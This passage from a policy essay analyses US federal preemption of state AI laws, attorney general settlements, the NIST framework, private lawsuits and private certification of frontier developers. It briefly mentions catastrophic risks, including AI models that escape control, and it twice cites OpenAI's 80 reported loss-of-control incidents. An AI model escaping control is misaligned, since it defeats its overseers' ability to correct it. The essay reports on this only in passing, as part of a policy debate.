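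### What each proposal would leave in place

Congress does have the authority to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits. On July 23, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted weapons and models that escape control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains the bill's terms.

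| Proposal | State rules it would block | State rules it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years in the House version | General laws, such as UDAP statutes |
| December 2025 order | None directly | Its request for a federal statute exempts child safety laws and states' own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | General laws; laws on how people deploy and use AI |
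| FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protections for minors; states' own purchases |

The draft's wording could reach further than the table suggests. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts would probably look more at what a state law does than at how legislators labeled it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state could not forbid a company to sell a chatbot that flirts with children if the only practical way to comply was to retrain the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost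 certainly preempt Colorado's new law and might preempt many state chatbot laws.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this by naming three subjects and protecting laws about minors. It targets statutes like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and an Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits. It would also improve on SB 53 in one respect, because companies would have to report loss of control, apparently even if no one was injured. Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to report many more of its 80 incidents.

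Tort suits are the least certain to survive federal preemption. Clauses that protect "generally applicable" laws would normally cover negligence, but the Supreme Court held in a 2008 case over a heart catheter that a damages verdict can count as a state requirement that federal law displaces. If a jury found a lab negligent for not hiring an outside auditor, the lab could argue that the verdict imposed a duty that Congress had barred states from imposing.

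### How preemption could move rules into settlements

A statute written for AI usually protects companies as well as restricting them. Colorado's has one enforcer and a period to fix mistakes, and general consumer law has neither. Suppose a landlord rejects 2,000 applicants with software and never tells them. Under the new Colorado law, a landlord that corrects this within 60 days would normally pay nothing. If Congress removed that law, the attorney general could still allege under the UDAP statute that hiding the software was deceptive. The most a court could award would be

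2,000 × $20,000 = $40 million.

The state would have a harder case because it would need to persuade a judge that the landlord's silence deceived someone. The landlord could face greater liability and would have no clear rule to follow. Both sides would have good reason to negotiate, and the settlement would probably include a notice requirement much like the one Congress had removed.

Something similar happened with cigarette advertising, which federal law has barred states from regulating on health grounds since 1969. Massachusetts nevertheless tried to restrict outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds, and in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001) the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the rule. By then cigarette billboards had already disappeared nationwide, because the companies had agreed to remove them in their 1998 settlement with the states, which could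 not have imposed that restriction by regulation.

In a second example, three years after federal law overrode the state guidelines on airfare advertising, the Supreme Court in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) blocked customers' consumer fraud claims over changes to a frequent-flyer program but let them sue the airline for breaking its own promises. If courts read a federal AI statute the same way, the commitments that OpenAI made to California and Delaware in 2025 would probably survive. An order imposed on OpenAI after a trial would be easier to attack, particularly if it required outside audits, so states would have one more reason to settle.

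Congress can also preempt lawsuits under state law if it writes the preemption clause broadly enough. The airline statute in *Wolens* blocked the fraud claims because it had no exception for general consumer law. The AI bills of 2026 have such an exception, so if enacted, they would leave lawsuits and settlements as states' main tools on the subjects they cover.

### The NIST framework as a defense

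States can also point companies toward the same practice without passing the same law. NIST, the federal standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. Under its four parts, a company *governs* by deciding who is responsible for an AI system, *maps* whom the system could affect, *measures* how it performs, and *manages* the problems it finds. For the landlord's software, this would mean naming someone to oversee it, checking which groups of tenants it rejects most often, and correcting or dropping it if the differences have no good explanation.

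Colorado's 2024 act required deployers' risk programs to be reasonable in light of the framework or a comparable standard. It also gave a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations, if they otherwise followed the framework. The 2026 law relies on notices, so it gives companies much less reason to adopt the framework.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or violence, or produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first allow 60 days to fix the violation. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

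The Texas defense applies to suits by the attorney general but not to tort claims, so an injured Texan can still sue the company for negligence. Ohio's defense for data breaches is the reverse. The Texas defense may matter less than it seems to, because the law already requires proof of intent, and a company that carefully measures its system for discrimination is unlikely to be discriminating on purpose. Its records would be useful mainly as evidence that it had no such intent.

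The framework can still spread beyond Texas, because a company that builds one risk program will usually use it everywhere. But it lists processes, which makes it closer to "reasonable security" than to the contrast ratios in the web accessibility guidelines. Two companies could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. The federal government can also change the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The Texas defense follows the latest version, so federal officials can change what qualifies for it without a vote in Congress or the Texas legislature. If Bullock is right that the Great American AI Act would preempt the Texas law, the act would remove the defense along with the prohibitions.

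### One national rule, or room for the states

The argument for uniform rules is strongest for the most advanced models. Obernolte and Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that developers build these systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Bullock adds that states lack the staff to supervise them. The Illinois law lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors under only vague requirements, and he expects auditors to compete by being easy on clients. A federal agency could license auditors and write detailed rules. He also notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones plan, and that California has no realistic way to make the company improve it.

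Without a statute, federal officials improvise, as they did in June 2026 when the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock still concludes that the June draft would do more harm than good, because it would also block any laws states might pass from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be much clearer.

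Thirty-six attorneys general of both parties had made the broader case against preemption in a letter to Congress in November 2025. They argued that states can respond quickly to new harms and had already done so, according to NAAG, with laws against sexual deepfakes, AI-driven spam calls and software that helps landlords set rents. The signers included the attorneys general of California, New York, Idaho, Louisiana and Tennessee, but not those of Texas or Colorado. The attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, but state legislatures passed these laws, and Congress had not offered a replacement for most of them.

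The letter's objections apply more strongly to the 2025 moratorium than to the FRONTIER Act, because nearly all of its examples concern how people use AI, and the bill would leave those laws alone. The remaining dispute is over the largest developers. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the June draft, said the draft would turn today's floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

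Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general would still do much of the enforcement. Those who opted in would receive incident reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. COPPA similarly lets states enforce a federal law, and states used it against Meta. Attorneys general could still interpret a single federal rule differently, but it would leave far less room for variation than fifty state statutes do.

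### After the November elections

Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that answers Carson's objection. It calls for "floor preemption," which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones.

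A federal floor can be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law gave companies seven days to report an incident. New York's stricter 72-hour deadline would stand, as would California's 24-hour deadline for emergencies, but California's ordinary 15-day deadline would not. Courts would have to decide harder cases, such as a state law that requires faster reports but keeps them secret. The labs would still face different state laws, although for a duty as easy to meet as reporting, they would probably follow the shortest deadline everywhere.

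Trump has called for a single federal standard and can veto a bill that lets states add to it. Democrats have little reason to accept a federal ceiling on state rules now that they are about to control the agenda. Congress therefore looks unlikely to pass a statute soon, and the task force can keep suing individual states in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the end of November and will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

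## What research across many cases finds

Until Congress acts, attorneys general and private lawyers will remain the main enforcers of AI safety. Several researchers have studied hundreds or thousands of cases at once. Their work is a better guide to how these enforcers usually behave than the tobacco, opioid and Meta settlements, which became famous because they were exceptional.

### Which cases attorneys general join

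Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, helped build the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) database of multistate settlements, which goes back to the early 1980s. In 2021 NAAG put the recent pace at 25 to 35 settlements a year and listed data privacy, lending, internet safety and robocalls among the main fields.

The coalitions tend to be very large or quite small. Of thirteen settlements NAAG lists for January to July 2021, six involved 39 or more AGs and seven involved 11 or fewer. The large ones concerned opioids, surgical mesh, a data breach and fraudulent charity calls. The small ones included settlements over a canceled school music trip and the prices on a food delivery app. Federal agencies took part in only two of the thirteen.

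The database probably makes cooperation look easier than it is. NAAG gives priority to recent cases that many states joined and generally leaves out single-state actions and investigations that ended without a formal resolution, so an investigation that collapsed because the states disagreed would not appear.

*An Integrated Model of U.S. State Attorney General Behavior in Multi-State Litigation* (Provost, 2010) examines whether states joined each of 172 multistate lawsuits between 1989 and 2002. AGs were more likely to join when consumer interests in their state were strong, when the misconduct was severe and when a large settlement was likely. The data are old, but the pattern fits the AI cases well. A chatbot that families blame for teenagers' deaths, made by a very rich company, meets all three conditions, while software that wrongly rejects a few hundred tenants may meet none.

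Party matters less than one might expect in settlements with companies. Nolette (2016), in *Commandeering Federalism*, argues that Republican AGs have little reason to refuse a settlement even if they dislike regulation, because the company will change its conduct nationwide whether 10 states sign or 50. A state that refuses only gives up its share of the money. Defendants also want every state to sign so that they can end all the claims together. Suits against the federal government are much more partisan. States filed 103 multistate suits against the first Trump administration in three years, and Democratic AGs led 96 of them, according to The Hill's *States sue Trump administration at record pace*.

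Money cannot fully explain this cooperation, because AGs also act together when there is none to collect. Weaver, Cease and Kromm (2026), in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*, count 47 AGs who signed a 2025 letter urging technology companies to curb deepfake pornography, about as many as signed the two chatbot letters that year.

Nolette's argument explains why an AG who opposes regulation signs a settlement anyway, but not why some AGs hold out for better terms, as Washington did with the opioid distributors and New Mexico did with Meta. It also assumes that a company will change its conduct everywhere, which is true of a single computer network but less true of a feature it can switch off by state.

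Nolette also thinks settlements influence companies that nobody sued. In Regulatory Oversight's *The Evolution of State Attorneys General*, a podcast recorded in 2022, he called settlements "business precedent," and the host, a defense lawyer, said he tells clients to read them as regulatory guidance. This is good evidence of what lawyers advise, but neither man estimated how many companies follow that advice.

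### Whether public enforcers also chase money

Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, argue that salaried government lawyers can have a stake in the size of a penalty, contrary to a common defense of public enforcement. Many states let the attorney general's office keep part of what it recovers, especially under antitrust and consumer protection laws. An office that hands everything to the treasury can still gain in reputation, because voters understand a record settlement more easily than a well-drafted injunction. In 2011 the Massachusetts AG's office reported recovering or saving more than $400 million on a budget of $37 million and called this a return of about ten to one.

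Lemos and Minzner expect such offices to bring more cases, care less about injunctive terms and compete with other enforcers for lucrative defendants. They reason mainly from incentives and did not measure how much these effects change outcomes. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, similarly argues that the federal securities regulator seeks visibility through large penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025). Provost's finding that larger settlements attract more states is consistent with Lemos and Minzner's theory. The Meta settlement partly contradicts it, since the states obtained both a lot of money and unusually detailed rules.

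Lemos and Minzner point out that a financial incentive can be useful where a public agency enforces too little. For example, a small state's consumer office with two or three lawyers might never open an AI case unless the recovery could pay for the next one.

### Why legislatures rely on private suits

Private plaintiffs bring most of the lawsuits that enforce federal statutes. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, counted more than 1.6 million such suits over a decade, about 97 percent of them private. The rate rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. *Legislating for Litigation* puts the private share at over 95 percent for 2017.

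Farhang attributes the rise largely to deliberate choices by Congress. By the late 1960s, liberal groups had come to see federal agencies as timid and too close to the industries they regulated. From 1969 on, Democrats usually controlled at least one chamber of Congress while a Republican was president, and they didn't trust the president's appointees to enforce their laws. Private suits allowed them to go around the agencies without paying for new ones. The Reagan administration tried and failed to reverse the policy. In January 2027, Democrats will again control at least one chamber under a Republican president.

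Congress encouraged these suits mainly by making the losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer and by raising damages. A simple model shows why both matter. Suppose a case costs C to bring and would win damages of D. If each side pays its own lawyer, the case is worth bringing only when the chance of winning exceeds C/D. If a losing defendant also pays the winner's lawyer, the chance has to exceed only

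C / (D + C).

A $2,000 claim that costs $30,000 to bring is not worth pursuing without fee shifting, even if victory is certain. With fee shifting, it is worth pursuing if the plaintiff has at least a 94 percent chance of winning. Those odds are much more likely in a case about a website with unlabeled buttons than in a dispute about whether a chatbot was defective. If 200 people can each claim $1,000 in one class action with fee shifting, and the total cost stays the same, the required chance falls to 13 percent.

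Actual case numbers respond as the model suggests. In 1991 Congress let victims of intentional job discrimination seek compensatory and punitive damages. Before then, most could recover little more than back pay. Federal job discrimination suits rose from about 8,000 in 1990 to more than 23,000 in 1998. In a separate study of the 1991 law, Farhang attributed a substantial part of the increase to the new damages, though a new disability law also added cases. In Illinois, biometric cases also multiplied after the 2019 ruling that plaintiffs need not show an injury, and passed 200 in the second year.

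Support for private suits no longer splits clearly by party. *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang 2021) examines bills in Congress from 1989 to 2018 that would have let individuals sue and recover their lawyers' fees. By 2015–18 the two parties supported such bills at roughly equal rates. Republicans still tended to oppose private suits against businesses but favored them on issues such as abortion, guns and religion. Child safety may not fit this pattern. Utah, for example, now lets people sue social media companies over harm to mental health (*Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II*).

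### Who negotiates mass-tort settlements

In *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (2017), Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Margaret Williams mapped the connections between the lawyers who lead MDLs and read the mass settlements they could find from a 22-year period. The same people led one MDL after another. This was true on both the plaintiffs' and defense sides. Every settlement they read contained at least one term that helped the defendant end the litigation, and nearly all contained a term that increased the fees of the lead plaintiffs' lawyers.

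Settlements that end the litigation often let the company withdraw unless a large share of plaintiffs accept. Merck's $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx in 2007 required at least 85 percent of plaintiffs in several categories to accept. Participating lawyers were also expected to recommend the deal to every eligible client, which puts a client with an unusually strong case in a difficult position.

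Burch and Williams could study only settlements that had become public, and they could not show that clients would have done better with less experienced lawyers, who might have settled for less. But the incentives they describe help explain why safety rules come mostly from attorneys general. A plaintiffs' lawyer on contingency who gives up $10 million of a settlement in exchange for a safer product loses the fee on that money. Some clients, especially parents who have lost a child, would happily accept that trade, but clients seldom control the negotiations.

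### Liability, safety and innovation

The best test of whether lawsuits can produce a common national practice comes from medicine. Courts used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area, and many states later switched to a national standard of care. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), the economist Michael Frakes found that the gap between a state's treatment rates and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the switch. Doctors evidently responded to the legal standard, but Frakes found no corresponding change in patients' health.

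Liability can also discourage useful products. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek failed, and the company went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, which were a tiny part of their business. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. Implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to the others. In 1998, Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers.

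The closest parallel in AI is probably a developer that releases a model for free and cannot control what others build with it. Like DuPont, it earns little from any one use and could be a tempting defendant. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the public earns much more from the product that creates the risk, so it has more reason to make that product safer and keep selling it.

By contrast, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier study by the same economists, found that medical device patents fell in states after they limited the liability of health care providers. A plausible explanation is that doctors who are less likely to be sued have less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. By the same logic, hospitals and schools that could be sued over a chatbot would pay more for a safe one. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs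 were associated with more research spending by manufacturers, and very high costs with less. These studies measure research spending and patents, so they provide little evidence of how many injuries liability prevents.

### AI disputes that reach a federal judge

For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched federal court opinions for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and kept 559 in which AI mattered to the dispute. They used a language model to sort most of the opinions by topic and checked a sample by hand.

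| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the lawsuit itself, such as a brief written by a chatbot | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct, including negligence | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | 4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% |

The number of opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but few concern injuries like those in the Garcia and Raine cases. Even the 38 opinions on harmful conduct include a business dispute over unpaid use of an AI service.

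Yu and Hutson compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. Safety problems and failures of AI systems make up 26 percent of the incidents, and disinformation and surveillance make up 8.5 percent, but neither category has a clear counterpart among the opinions. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance account for 15 percent of incidents, while discrimination and fairness account for only 4 percent of opinions. The comparison is rough because one researcher matched the categories, and incidents often reach the database through news reports. But the researchers explain the gaps convincingly by noting that negligence law usually requires an actual injury, so a near miss gives nobody a case. Most of OpenAI's 80 losses of control would probably never have produced a private lawsuit, but California could sue without having been injured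 itself.

Judges also end many cases before considering the harm. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. The plaintiff may also have agreed in the terms of service to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Yu and Hutson report that both obstacles often end AI cases early, but they do not count how often. An arbitration clause generally does not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to it.

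The study covers only federal opinions and ends in April 2026. It misses cases that settled without a written opinion and nearly everything in state courts, where the states have brought their suits over AI. Governments were the plaintiffs in only 21 of the opinions, a count that greatly understates the states' role.

### Should individuals be able to enforce AI laws?

The most persuasive argument against a private right of action for AI is that enforcement requires judgment. Goldberg and Hansen argue that when an AI system makes a mistake, somebody has to work out whether the developer, the company using it or the user was at fault, and whether a fine would do any good. An official can decide to let a company fix the problem, but a lawyer who earns a fee from each violation has no reason to. American history gives this argument some support. Governments once paid many prosecutors for each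 conviction, but largely abandoned the practice by the early twentieth century, partly because it made prosecutors overzealous, as Lemos and Minzner recount. Goldberg and Hansen add that a class settlement can pay small sums to thousands of uninjured people while extinguishing the claims of the few who suffered real harm.

Supporters of private suits can answer that most violations would go unpunished without them. AGs have small staffs and, according to Provost's evidence, prefer severe cases with a lot of money at stake. A midsize company that uses AI to screen tenants could break the law for years without an AG contacting it, as Texas employers could under the state's biometric law. Officials also lose elections, and their successors may drop their priorities. Congress turned to private plaintiffs in the 1970s because they do not depend on who is in office.

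The studies support parts of both arguments. Private rights of action clearly produce many more lawsuits when plaintiffs can recover legal fees and fixed damages. The claim that public enforcers are indifferent to money is much weaker than Goldberg and Hansen suggest. But the research does not show that more lawsuits would make AI safer. The website cases are discouraging, since most major home pages still have detectable faults despite thousands of suits a year. The implant study also does not show that private suits would drive AI companies out of business or abroad.

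A legislature can allow private suits without adopting the Illinois model. It can require an actual injury, allow one recovery per person and still make the losing company pay the plaintiff's lawyer, and California's companion chatbot law comes close to this. A private right to sue makes most sense where the rule is clear and the victim identifiable, as when a chatbot fails to refer a suicidal user to a hotline. It would do little about dangerous testing inside a lab, where there may be no victim until it is too late to prevent the harm. Goldberg and Hansen wrote in 2025 that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed, but California, Washington, Oregon and Tennessee have since passed chatbot laws that include one.

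### Certification instead of tort suits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing part of tort liability with private oversight. The government would license several private bodies to set safety standards for the most advanced developers and check that they comply. A developer could choose one and submit to its inspections. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, nobody could bring a tort suit against the developer over a customer's misuse of its models. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply, so attorneys general would keep their main tools.

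Ball wants several competing certification bodies because nobody yet knows which safety methods work best. They would certify whole companies rather than individual models, since models change almost weekly. Their reviews would therefore cover internal testing, which many rules about released models miss. A certifier could also pass safety information between labs that might face antitrust suits if they shared it directly.

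The protection would depend on what counts as misuse. It would probably block the widow's suit over the Florida State shooting, since the gunman was a ChatGPT user who planned a crime. The Raine case is harder to predict, because OpenAI has argued that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death. If a court accepted that argument, certification could end many of the families' suits. The protection would not cover the Hugging Face attack, which involved no customer.

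Certification would also depend on the lawsuits it is meant to replace. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance each year of a $2 billion judgment over misuse. Avoiding that risk is worth

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year,

so it would accept a certifier whose demands cost less than that. If courts decided that developers are rarely responsible for what users do, the protection would be worth almost nothing and few developers would volunteer. Strong tort law would therefore make Ball's plan work better, and weak tort law would leave it with little to offer.

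Ball's system includes safeguards against certifiers that compete by being lenient, and research suggests that this danger is serious. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. Developers in Ball's system would choose their own certifiers, so the government would need to recheck the certifiers' work in much the same way.
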